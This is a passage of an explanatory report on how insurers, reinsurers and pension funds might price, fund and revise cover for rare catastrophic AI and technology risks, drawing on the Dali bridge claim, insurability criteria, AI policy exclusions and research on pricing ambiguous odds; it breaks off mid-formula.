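# Could reinsurers and other long-horizon institutions price and fund long-term risks from AI and other technologies?

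## How insurers and reinsurers carry large losses

In insurance, many people or companies each pay a small, certain sum so that the few who suffer a loss can recover its cost. Insurers sell this protection to households and firms. Reinsurers sell it to insurers, mostly for losses larger than one insurer can comfortably bear. Several researchers, insurers and start-ups now propose using the same methods for rare catastrophes that new technologies, especially AI, might cause. Under these proposals, an insurer or investor would price the risk, someone would pay for protection before any loss, and prices and safety conditions would change as evidence came in.

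Here, a long-term societal risk is one whose harm would reach far beyond the responsible company and its customers, that is unlikely to occur in any one year, and to which exposure lasts for decades. Examples include an AI model that helps attackers shut down hospitals and payment systems in several countries at once, an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and starts a pandemic, and a reactor meltdown that leaves a region uninhabitable for a generation. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year adds up to about a 5% chance over fifty years. Most property and liability policies last twelve months, so an underwriter could spend a whole career selling cover against such an event at a badly wrong price without finding out.

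### Pooling, premiums and capital

If 10,000 houses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, and each fire would cost $300,000, the expected loss (the chance of a loss in a year multiplied by its size, summed over all possible losses) is $300 per house, or $3 million in total. Each owner faces either no loss or a ruinous one, but an insurer that covers all the houses can expect about ten fires, give or take three. With a million houses, it can expect about 1,000 fires, give or take 32, so the uncertainty falls from roughly a third of expected claims to about 3%. This is called pooling, and it works because one house burning down has little bearing on whether another will.

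If the 10,000 houses were all in one dry valley, and the 1 in 1,000 were the chance each year of a single wildfire destroying them all, the expected loss would still be $3 million a year. But the insurer would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of owing $3 billion, and every further house it covered in the valley would add to that amount. Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the danger that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. A flaw in a widely used AI model would be much more like the wildfire than like the scattered house fires.

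An insurer that charged only the expected loss would have no margin for bad years and nothing to offer the shareholders whose money stands behind its promises. It therefore adds a risk load, a charge for uncertainty and for the capital it must hold. Leaving out running costs and tax, a simple version of the sum is:

premium = expected loss + capital held × (return investors want − return the capital earns)

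*Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026), by the large reinsurance broker Aon, estimates that shareholders in reinsurers want a return of 8–10% a year, while reinsurers' investments yield just under 4%. Suppose a reinsurer promises to pay $100 million if a 1-in-100-year event happens, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. If the reinsurer has to set aside the full $100 million, which earns 4% when shareholders want 9%, the premium must cover the missing 5%, a risk load of $5 million, as well as the expected loss. The buyer therefore pays $6 million. If the reinsurer has also made many unrelated promises, say on Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes, it might need only $25 million of capital for this one, because the promises are very unlikely to all fall due in the same year. The risk load then drops to $1.25 million and the premium to $2.25 million. The industry compares such prices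 by dividing the premium by the most the policy can pay, a measure that the Griffith Insurance Education Foundation (2026) uses for the relative cost of reinsurance. Here it is 6% in the first case and 2.25% in the second.

On these figures, premiums reward safety only weakly. If the buyer halves the chance of the disaster, the expected loss falls from $1 million to $500,000, but a reinsurer that must set aside the full $100 million still needs its $5 million. The premium therefore falls from $6 million to $5.5 million, a discount of about 8%. With the better-spread portfolio, the discount is 22%. The price depends less on an event's probability when the event is rarer and harder to diversify.

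The law partly determines how much capital an insurer holds. The European Union's Solvency II rules require enough to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. Rating agencies apply their own tests, and reinsurers care about the results because their customers do. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* estimates that a year of natural catastrophes bad enough to occur only once in 250 years would cost twenty reinsurers about 21% of their capital on average. Reinsurers pay for an ordinary year's catastrophes from a budget, which is in effect their expected loss, and hold capital for years when losses far exceed it. The budget for 2025 was about $21.5 billion, and actual losses were $14.5 billion.

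Insurers have two other ways to avoid promising more than they can pay. They can set a policy limit, which is the most they will pay under one policy. They can also divide coverage for a large loss into layers, each covering the part of the loss between two amounts and each with its own carrier.

### From a ship to its reinsurers

The collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge is a recent example of how insurance layers work. The container ship Dali struck the bridge and brought it down on 26 March 2024. Maryland settled its claims against the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its operator, Synergy Marine, for $2.25 billion in May 2026, as the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) records. The ship's insurers expect to pay at least $2.8 billion, including other claims, according to Container News' *Dali owners settle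 USD 2.25 billion Maryland claim*. The cost of a new bridge accounts for close to 90% of that total.

Neither company had to raise such a sum. Shipowners buy liability cover from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by the companies they insure. Twelve clubs, which together cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, share their large claims through the International Group of P&I Clubs. The Group divides a claim of $2.8 billion into the following layers.

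| Slice of the claim | Who carries it | Share of $2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | The ship's own club | $10 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | The twelve clubs together | $90 million |
| $100 million to $750 million | Reinsurers, first layer | $650 million |
| $750 million to $1.5 billion | Reinsurers, second layer | $750 million |
| $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion | Reinsurers, third layer | $600 million |
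| $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion | Reinsurers, "overspill" cover | $700 million |

The club that sold the policy bears less than half a percent of the bill. The clubs together bear somewhat more than the table suggests, because they own Hydra, a Bermuda reinsurer that takes a share of the pooled claims and of the reinsurance layers. Insurers that carry a low layer pay claims often and charge mainly for expected loss, while those that carry the top layer hardly ever pay, charge mainly for being ready to pay, and have almost no claims from which to check the price. Insurance Business' *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* describes losses to the higher layers as no longer theoretical and the price of those layers for 2027–28 as unsettled. The clubs expect the Dali claim to grow, and in February 2026 they raised the programme's ceiling to $3.35 billion. Above that ceiling,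 the clubs would have to draw on their own reserves, which total $6.8 billion, or charge their shipowners extra.

Reinsurers pass on part of the risk they take. The twenty in the S&P sample pass on, on average, about half of their exposure to 1-in-250-year natural catastrophes. Some of it goes to other reinsurers and some to the capital market, where investors such as pension funds put up cash in advance, collect a share of the premium, and lose the cash if the disaster happens. They may do this through a catastrophe bond or a "sidecar", a company set up to take on a share of one reinsurer's business. None of the accounts of the Dali claim covers what its reinsurers passed on. Investors have mostly bought the risk of storms and earthquakes, where the damage is known within months. They have only recently begun to take on liability business, where a court may need years to settle the amount.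 If harm from AI led to insurance claims at all, much of it would lead to liability claims.

### Harm to others and harm to oneself

The clubs had sold liability cover, which pays for harm that the policyholder does to others. Maryland had also bought first-party cover, which pays for the policyholder's own losses. ACE American, which insured the bridge itself, paid Maryland its full policy limit of $350 million within weeks, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. Maryland did not have to prove fault, only that the insured bridge had collapsed. By contrast, the state's liability claim took more than two years. An insurer that has paid its customer can usually pursue whoever caused the damage, and ACE American later reached a $350 million settlement with Grace Ocean and Synergy Marine.

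Liability insurance covers only what the law makes the policyholder owe. Grace Ocean and Synergy Marine at first asked to limit their liability to just under $44 million, which maritime law allows in some circumstances. If that cap had held for every claim, the ship's club would have paid $10 million, the pooled clubs about $34 million, and the reinsurers nothing. The US Department of Justice puts the economic loss at $5 billion or more, and almost all of it would have stayed with Maryland, its property insurer and the businesses that used the port.

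Like the clubs, an insurer of a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) would pay only what a court could make the developer pay, so its premium could reflect only that part of the harm. Where no statute or precedent makes the developer liable, there is almost nothing to insure, and a low premium does not show that the model is safe. A hospital could still insure its own losses from an AI-assisted attack, but the hospital would then pay the premium, which would give the developer no reason to reduce the risk.

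### How much capital there is

Aon estimates that global reinsurance capital reached a record $800 billion on 30 June 2026 (Wells, 2026, *Aon sees ‘more flexible’ reinsurance market in 2027 as capital hits $800bn*). Outside investors supplied $144.5 billion of it (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*). Gallagher Re, a rival broker, puts the total at $688 billion on the same date in its *Reinsurance Market Report* (2026). The two brokers' figures for outside investors' capital are close. Nearly all of the gap is in reinsurers' own capital, because Gallagher Re counts only the part dedicated to reinsurance. Either total can fall quickly, as Aon's did during 2022, from $675 billion to $575 billion.

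Institutional investors hold about a hundred times as much capital as reinsurers. Thinking Ahead Institute's *Global Pension Assets Study* (2026) counts $68.3 trillion of pension assets in 22 markets at the end of 2025, and preliminary OECD figures reported by IPE put the total at $72.3 trillion for a wider set of countries. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, hold another $15 trillion, according to Global SWF (2026). Pension and sovereign wealth assets together come to $83–87 trillion, perhaps with some overlap. This report uses these totals instead of the round figures in Integral ILS's *Introduction to Natural Catastrophe Reinsurance* (2025), which are $750 billion for reinsurers and $80 trillion for institutions.

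Integral ILS, which manages reinsurance investments, says natural catastrophes are a systemic threat to reinsurers but a way for pension funds to diversify. S&P thinks the industry could probably absorb more than $300 billion of insured losses without the twenty reinsurers' capital dropping below its 99.99% confidence level, in part because these companies bear only about a fifth of such losses. Integral ILS's tentative guess for a worst-case hurricane is $750 billion. That is nearly as much as all the reinsurance capital in the world, but less than 1% of the $85 trillion in the larger pool, and stock markets can lose that much in an afternoon.

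The contrast is weaker for AI. Pension funds in the seven largest pension markets keep 48% of their assets in shares, and the Thinking Ahead Institute credits the AI investment boom with part of the strong share returns of 2025. A catastrophe that discredited AI could cost a fund its reinsurance investment and a good part of its share portfolio in the same week. Less of this money is also available than the total suggests, because 63% of pension assets in those markets are in defined-contribution plans, where savers bear the investment losses themselves.

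Reinsurers have capital to spare and are looking for more to insure. They earned an annualised 15.5% on their equity in the first half of 2026, well above what their shareholders require, and competition among them cut the price of US catastrophe cover by 15–25% at mid-year. A shortage of money is therefore a poor explanation for how little catastrophic AI risk the market carries.

### Three tasks in one proposal

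Insuring long-term risk combines three jobs. The first is pricing the risk, which means estimating the expected loss, adding a risk load and charging the total to whoever creates the danger. The second is funding protection before the loss, either by setting money aside for victims or by paying for things that make the disaster less likely or less severe, such as vaccine factories or independent tests of AI models. The third is revising premiums, limits and safety requirements as evidence arrives.

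An institution can be good at paying for losses and poor at preventing them. Before the Dali left port, the shipping clubs had arranged $3.1 billion to pay claims. That money could replace a bridge, but it was not meant to pay for barriers around the old bridge's piers. The clubs also revise their terms every year. For 2026–27 their reinsurance rates fell for most kinds of ship, as the UK P&I Club told its members, but rose 15% for container ships, to about $1.02 per gross ton. A ship of the Dali's size now owes roughly $97,000 a year towards reinsurance. Araullo, in *Container shipowners face major P&I reinsurance rate hike for 2026-27*, attributes the higher costs to claims in the clubs' pool and to war cover. Revising terms after losses is of little use for a catastrophe so severe that the first one must be prevented.

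Reinsurers know how to price risks and revise those prices, but a reinsurer that paid for pandemic prevention would bear the whole cost while its competitors and the uninsured shared the benefit. Pension funds have the money but mostly lack underwriters. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, argues in *Risks are becoming more global and more volatile* (2026) that its industry can help with prevention as well as pay claims. Munich Re sells cover for AI risks, so it has an interest in this argument. It concedes that AI insurance does not yet have standards like those it helped establish for cyber insurance.

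## Which risks can be insured, and what AI cover exists today

If reinsurers have spare capital and still carry little AI risk, the risk itself may be the obstacle. A risk is insurable to the extent that it meets the conditions under which private insurers will cover it. People who call a risk uninsurable may mean that no insurer could cover it at a price anyone would pay, or only that insurers are not yet willing to cover it. That reluctance can fade as claims data accumulate and competitors enter the market. If no private insurer could carry the risk, some other institution, such as a government fund, would have to.

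### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers usually judge whether a risk can be insured by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to ordinary business losses from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. They wrote for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers. The table shows their findings alongside a much larger loss, the earlier example of an AI-assisted attack on hospitals and payment systems in several countries.

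| Criterion | Generative AI in business, from Jia and colleagues | The attack on hospitals and payment systems |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness: losses happen by chance | Hard to judge while nobody systematically validates the systems | Mostly met, since neither the developer nor the hospitals choose to be attacked |
| Maximum possible loss: the insurer could pay the worst claim | AI-written code could disrupt services on a massive scale | A policy limit caps each claim, but not the number of claims |
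| Average loss: moderate and predictable | Potentially high, with few past losses to average | No past attack of this kind to average |
| Loss frequency: losses are common enough to count | Too little data now, but enough in the medium term | Data would stay scarce, because the event is so rare |
| Information asymmetry: the insurer knows roughly what the buyer knows | Insurers struggle to verify how businesses manage AI | The developer knows far more about its model and safeguards |
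| Adequate premiums: enough for the insurer, affordable for the buyer | Uncertainty raises the price, which may shut out small firms | Depends on how much capital the insurer must hold |
| Acceptable limits: enough cover to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | Limits in the tens of millions, losses in the billions |
| Public policy: cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased output may make some cover unacceptable | Governments want victims paid, but not reckless developers protected |
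| Legal permissibility: the law allows the cover and defines what it must pay | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing | Courts may disagree on what a developer owes for an attacker's crime |

Jia and colleagues coloured each criterion green for minimal challenges, yellow for some, and red where generative AI violates insurability under traditional insurance models. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives two different counts of these ratings. One passage lists three reds, five yellows and a green, while another lists three reds and describes the other six criteria as at risk, leaving no green. CSIS also names loss frequency as a red in one place and average loss in another. Average loss better fits the wording in Jia and colleagues, who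 expect AI losses to become frequent enough to measure. They place all the reds among the first five criteria, which concern whether an insurer can work out a price, and they call the exercise subjective.

CSIS concludes that any premium is a guess because the average loss is so unpredictable, but its examples are three different kinds of loss. An Air Canada chatbot's bad advice led to a loss of 812 Canadian dollars, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who faked its executives on a video call, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement. CSIS attributes all three to AI systems that confidently generate false content. Averaging them is as useless as averaging bicycle thefts with factory fires, a problem insurers avoid by pricing thefts and fires separately.

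Information asymmetry is harder to fix. It leads to moral hazard, where insured companies have less incentive to take care because someone else bears the loss, and to adverse selection, where the riskiest companies are the keenest to buy. Jia and colleagues found signs of adverse selection in a survey of 600 people who influence corporate insurance decisions in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. Firms that had suffered severe AI failures wanted cover most, while frequent minor failures made little difference. More than 90% of respondents wanted cover for generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% on top of their present insurance costs. Jia and colleagues find that willingness surprisingly high and advise caution. Many respondents may also misjudge their existing cover, since more than 60% of medium and large firms believed it included these risks.

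### One hundred policies and one cause

An insurer can check most of Berliner's criteria one policy at a time, but the worst problem with a large AI loss appears only when the insurer considers all its policies together.

Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 billion loss. Its expected loss is $1 billion a year whether or not the losses are related. If they are independent, six or more occur in only about 0.05% of years, so $5 billion of capital is enough in the rest. If a single cause produces all 100 losses together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of $100 billion in claims, and otherwise has none. Even with $99 billion of capital, it would fail in 1% of years, twice the rate that the EU's Solvency II rules allow.

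Capital costs money, so correlation also raises the price. The table assumes, as before, that shareholders want a 9% return on capital that earns 4%. The middle row also assumes that each policyholder uses one of three AI models, each with a 1% chance a year of failing all its users at once.

| How the losses are related | Capital held | Chance that claims exceed it in a year | Premium per policy |
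|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $5 billion | 0.05% | $12.5 million |
| Three groups, each hit together | $34 billion | 0.03% | $27 million |
| All hit together | $100 billion | None | $60 million |

The middle row is the closest to how businesses now use AI. Most build on foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models supplied by a few developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80% of deployments to three providers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and whose business depends on solving this problem. With three providers instead of one, the insurer needs two thirds less capital, but still almost seven times as much as it would for independent losses.

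A defect in a model would seldom affect every user. A flaw in how it reads medical scans would not affect a bank, and some companies can switch to a second provider. But even a weak link between policies matters, and the usual solvency test can miss it. Suppose that nine tenths of each policy's 1% chance of a claim comes from causes specific to that company, and one tenth from a flaw in a model that all 100 share. An insurer with $5 billion of capital would fail in about 0.13% of years, well within the 1-in-200 standard. But in about three quarters of those failures it would owe $100 billion or more. The insurer would see no warning in its claims record either, because the shared flaw has only a 1% chance of causing claims in any decade.

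Kevin Kalinich of Aon, whom CSIS quotes, worries that a mistake by one AI provider could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses. CSIS cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as an example from conventional software.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Insurers already carry a good deal of AI risk that they never chose to take. Most business policy wording predates generative AI and does not mention it, so an insurer may have to pay for an AI-related loss that the policy's author never considered. The industry calls this silent cover. EconoFact notes that cyber and general liability policies already cover many AI-related risks, and Trout and colleagues think most of insurers' AI exposure comes from such cover and is unpriced. If attackers used an AI model to shut down a hospital, the insurer might well have to pay under the hospital's ordinary cyber policy.

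Insurers have begun asking US state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. According to CSIS, the technology news site The Information reported on 23 April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Some of the wording is very broad. An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer could refuse a claim merely because the other side's lawyer alleged that AI played a part. Verisk, which writes standard forms for US insurers, issued narrower exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026.

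Some insurers that have approval to exclude AI may not do so. AIG obtained approval but says it has no current plans to apply the exclusion. CSIS thinks exclusions could become normal in the next round of renewals.

CSIS also illustrates the retreat with a grid of 14 kinds of AI loss and eight types of policy, in which 90 of the 112 combinations count as excluded. The grid is weaker evidence than it looks, because it adapts work that Aon published in 2023, before the recent filings, and because many of its gaps have nothing to do with AI. An employment policy, for example, does not cover patent infringement even when no AI is involved.

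Insurers may struggle to enforce AI exclusions against the losses that matter most here. EconoFact points out that an insurer may be unable to prove that an attacker used AI to write malware. A cyber insurer could therefore exclude AI-related losses, stop charging for that risk, and still have to pay after a large AI-assisted attack.

### What specialist policies cover

A small market has developed for the AI risks that general insurers are excluding. The oldest product, Munich Re's aiSure, dates from 2018. A company that sells an AI tool guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re pays if the tool falls short. The price rises with use, each guarantee has its own limit, and regular reports let Munich Re notice early if many tools are failing together. This cover suits measurable failures, such as a fraud detector that misses too much fraud. It would not cover a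 stranger's claim against the developer of a dangerous model.

Other policies pay for liability. Armilla arranges cover for losses from AI errors, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million and ties the cover to an audit against its own safety standard. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. CSIS puts the highest limits in this market at $25–50 million per policyholder. The $2.8 billion Dali claim is 56 times the top of that range.

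*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps which insurers covered which AI threats as of May 2026. Three people used public documents to code how each of 26 insurance products and exclusions treats each of 55 threats, mostly taken from published lists of security weaknesses. The paper then sorts the threats into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Why they fall there |
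|---|---|---|
| Covered | Invented facts in a model's output; copyright claims; a model that grows less accurate over time | Losses are mostly separate, and contracts cap them |
| Silent | Staff who use unapproved AI tools; attacks that run up a company's computing bill | Older wording neither includes nor excludes them clearly |
| Excluded | Drawings and code that AI produces for architects and engineers | Some insurers have decided not to carry them |
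| Outside private insurance | One foundation-model failure that hits many policyholders; false statements to investors about a company's AI | Losses strike together, or the policyholder causes them on purpose |

Of the 461 combinations in which an insurer took a visible position, Leung and colleagues coded 243 as covered, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. They counted a loss as covered if an insurer's advertising named it, regardless of the contract's terms, and they describe the 243 as an upper bound. The count also treats all policies alike, whatever their limits, so it doesn't measure how much money the cover would provide.

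The amount of cover on offer does not follow the number of known incidents either. *Coverage Without Casualties?*, a companion paper, compares the same threats with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover a model's gradual loss of accuracy, which had no recorded incidents, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public records probably miss gradual failures, since these rarely make the news. Still, the pattern suggests that insurers have started with losses they can define in a contract.

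Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the last tier mixes different problems. Insurers have never paid for deliberate lies to investors, with or without AI. The tier also includes AI agents that can read private data, take in material from strangers and send messages out, a combination that lets an attacker trick them into leaking the data. The remedy for that is to redesign the agent. Leung and colleagues see only the shared failure of a foundation model as a new problem for insurance, and they found no product that covers its combined effect on many policyholders.

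### What OpenAI and Anthropic can buy

An AI developer faces claims from far more people than any one business using its models does. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, with Aon as its broker. Semafor notes that accounts of the amount conflict. Even $300 million would be about a tenth of the cover the shipping clubs had arranged for the Dali.

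Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised to reimburse some customers for certain losses without any upper limit, and the insurance that protects its directors and officers is becoming more expensive.

Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers its parent's own risks. A captive can set money aside systematically and buy reinsurance for losses beyond that amount. Apart from that, as CSIS observes, it only moves the parent's money from one part of its balance sheet to another. Developers protect themselves more cheaply through their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months. A hospital that had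 signed such terms could recover very little from OpenAI, although its patients, who never agreed to them, could still sue.

Anthropic described the remaining gap in insurance cover in its S-1, the filing it made on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). The filing's only statement about Anthropic's current policies is that they "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

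Companies write such warnings broadly so that shareholders cannot later claim they weren't told, which makes the warning poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence that Anthropic lacks the cover, since a company selling shares would have good reason to mention a large policy if it had one.

China's government is trying to expand the market for AI insurance. CSIS reports that in 2026 the government announced measures to make this insurance cheaper, more effective and easier for businesses to get, as part of its effort to speed up the use of AI. PICC, a state-controlled insurer, is testing a policy for companies whose AI services infringe someone's copyright or portrait rights or damage their reputation. The policy covers ordinary business risks, not catastrophes, but it shows that a government can change what insurers are willing to sell.

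### How much of this is appetite

Everyday AI losses are called "uninsurable" mostly because some insurers don't want to cover them. Other insurers sell cover for the same losses, and Leung and colleagues describe exclusion as more a choice about market structure than a sign that the losses fail Berliner's criteria. An insurer can also make almost any single loss bearable by limiting how much it will pay. The $300 million of cover reported for OpenAI is less than 0.04% of the $800 billion that Aon counts as global reinsurance capital, so the industry could easily absorb the loss of the full amount.

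Not knowing the probability of a loss is also a weaker reason to refuse cover than it seems, at least when the insurer sets aside the full amount it has promised. On the figures used above, $1 billion of cover costs $51 million if the yearly chance of loss is 0.1%, and $50 million of that is the cost of tying up capital. If the chance is 5%, the cover costs $100 million, so a fiftyfold difference in the estimated probability only about doubles the price. Investors who could not tell 0.1% from 5% would probably demand more than a 9% return, but they could not lose more than they had put in.

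Correlation, by contrast, is part of the risk itself, and enthusiasm does not remove it. Leung and colleagues argue, without giving figures, that no buyer would plausibly pay a premium high enough to cover every policy failing together. In the example of 100 policies, the price rises from $12.5 million to $60 million. That would put off most of the firms in the survey by Jia and colleagues, where the highest band on offer was more than 20% on top of existing insurance costs. It might not put off a developer. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and $60 million is under 0.4% of that.

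Developers may not want the cover. If a catastrophe bankrupted a developer, its shareholders would lose no more than the value of their shares, however many victims went unpaid, so they gain little from insuring against losses far larger than the company's assets. Low demand may therefore partly explain why the market is missing, which is one argument for making cover compulsory.

The supply of cover is also limited. An insurer that carried the 100 linked policies would need $100 billion, an eighth of all reinsurance capital by Aon's count. Reinsurers would have to divert much of that from hurricanes and earthquakes, which they could do at a high enough price. But they could not cover a loss of several trillion dollars, because it would exceed all their capital.

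Trout and colleagues draw a similar line. They believe businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers pooled their incident data and agreed on safety standards. But for now, they advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at a foundation-model provider. They suggest covering the largest losses through an industry mutual, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. Trout's employer would profit from a larger private market, so his advice to exclude provider failures from ordinary policies deserves more weight than his optimism about what else insurers could cover.

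## Putting a price on a catastrophe that has never happened

Every example so far has taken the yearly chance of a loss as given. A home insurer can work out that chance by counting past fires, but no AI catastrophe has happened. An underwriter therefore has to break the chance into parts that somebody can estimate, combine those estimates, and decide how much extra to charge in case they are wrong.

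### How often, times how bad

Actuaries usually model rare losses in two parts: how often events happen and how much each one costs. If N events occur over some period and cost Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The simplest version of the calculation uses the compound Poisson model. It assumes that events occur independently at a constant average rate, and that the cost of one event doesn't affect the cost of another. The expected yearly loss is then the average number of events per year multiplied by their average cost. A disaster that happens on average once in 50 years and costs $20 billion has an expected loss of $400 million a year. So do small accidents that happen on average 20 times a year and cost $20 million each. But the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $90 million for the accidents and $2.8 billion for the disaster, which is why an insurer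 needs much more capital to cover the disaster.

With a long record, an underwriter can estimate the yearly rate of an event by dividing the number of events by the number of years. With no events, this gives a rate of zero, which isn't credible. As a rule of thumb, T years without an event are enough to reject, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/T a year. ChatGPT brought generative AI into wide use about four years ago, and four years without a catastrophe rule out only an average of more than one every 16 months. Ruling out more than one a century would take 300 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

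Underwriters can instead estimate the likelihood of each step that leads to a catastrophe. For the attack on hospitals in several countries, suppose experts expect two serious attempts a year (all the figures here are invented). They think each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past an AI developer's safeguards, and that an attack that gets past them has a 10% chance of shutting the hospitals down. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.01 shutdowns a year, or one a century. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from once in four years to once in 2,700. The 10% estimate also applies only to attackers who have already beaten the safeguards. They are probably more skilled than most, and an expert who forgets this will set the estimate too low.

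Severity is easier to estimate than frequency, because a hospital that closes for a week loses about the same amount whether a person or an AI wrote the malware. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) prices cover for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. It estimates the size of losses from scenarios, then checks those estimates against outside records. Cyber claims show what a loss consists of, software post-mortems show how operations fail, and AI incident databases show which harms are specific to AI. The paper does not use these records to estimate how often agents will cause losses, because agents have no systematic claims history.

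### What underwriters charge for not knowing

Underwriters face some events whose odds everyone accepts, such as car accidents, and others whose odds experts dispute, such as a large earthquake in a particular city. The economist Frank Knight drew that distinction in 1921. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) add a third category, events that nobody has thought of, and argue that frontier AI has many of them.

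Insurance costs a good deal more when the odds are disputed. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) surveyed the people who set prices at three stages of the insurance chain. Each actuary was asked to price a warranty on 100,000 computer parts, each of which would cost $100 to repair, once assuming the failure rate was well established and once assuming it was only a best estimate. The table converts the median answers into a premium per part.

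| Chance of failure | Expected loss | Separate failures, known odds | Separate failures, ambiguous odds | All fail together, known odds | All fail together, ambiguous odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

Ambiguity made the most difference when failures were rare and struck together, a category that would include an AI catastrophe. At a 1% chance, it multiplied the premium by nine. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each scenario, so the exact ratios mean little, but ambiguity raised the premium in every row.

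When parts fail independently, even an insurer that does not mind ambiguity has reason to charge extra for an uncertain failure rate. If the true rate is 2% instead of 1%, the estimate is wrong for every part at once, which adds an accumulation risk. Kunreuther and colleagues point out that this argument no longer applies when all the parts fail together, so an insurer indifferent to ambiguity should charge the same whether the rate is known or uncertain. Yet this is where the actuaries added most. They may still have had a commercial reason, because when several insurers bid on a risk with disputed odds, the one that most underestimates it tends to win the customer.

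Underwriters and reinsurers showed the same pattern less strongly. For a 1% chance that an underground chemical tank would leak and cause $1 million of damage, an expected loss of $10,000, underwriters charged about $17,500 when the odds and damage were both certain and $32,300 when neither was. Uncertainty raised reinsurers' prices by 42% for an earthquake risk and doubled them for a batch of defective products. Only 9% of the reinsurers replied, so the researchers also interviewed some of them. Those interviewed said they would usually cover a risk on which experts disagreed, but at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that an important fact was missing or that the information was unreliable.

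For AI, that may matter more than the size of the loading. A developer knows far more about its model than any insurer does, so an underwriter has good reason to suspect that important information is missing. Giving insurers better access to the model might do more to make cover available than improving their estimate of the odds.

Loadings for ambiguity can also accumulate. An actuary may add one, an underwriter may add another without knowing about the first, and a reinsurer may do so again. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that each should write down what they added. One actuary in the study had done so, multiplying the expected loss by 1.25 and labelling the step "Conf factor".

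### Writing the catastrophe down first

More research can narrow the odds of a known event, but an underwriter cannot research an event that is missing from the list. Carpenter and colleagues propose lengthening the list deliberately, in repeated rounds of what they call dark speculation:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government office, writes one catastrophe as a detailed story, setting out who does what, where and in what order.
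2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the story is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates for kinds of disaster that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts on another.

In one of the paper's stories, a terrorist uses an AI model to make a nerve agent and leaves it in twenty New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 people before the system closes. Underwriters can use details such as the number of passengers in their calculations. The most useful stories also include a turning point where a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the loss. In this one, the terrorist's request to the AI model could have alerted the security services.

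The combined figure is

estimate = (rate × average cost of observed events) + (rate × average cost of imagined events)

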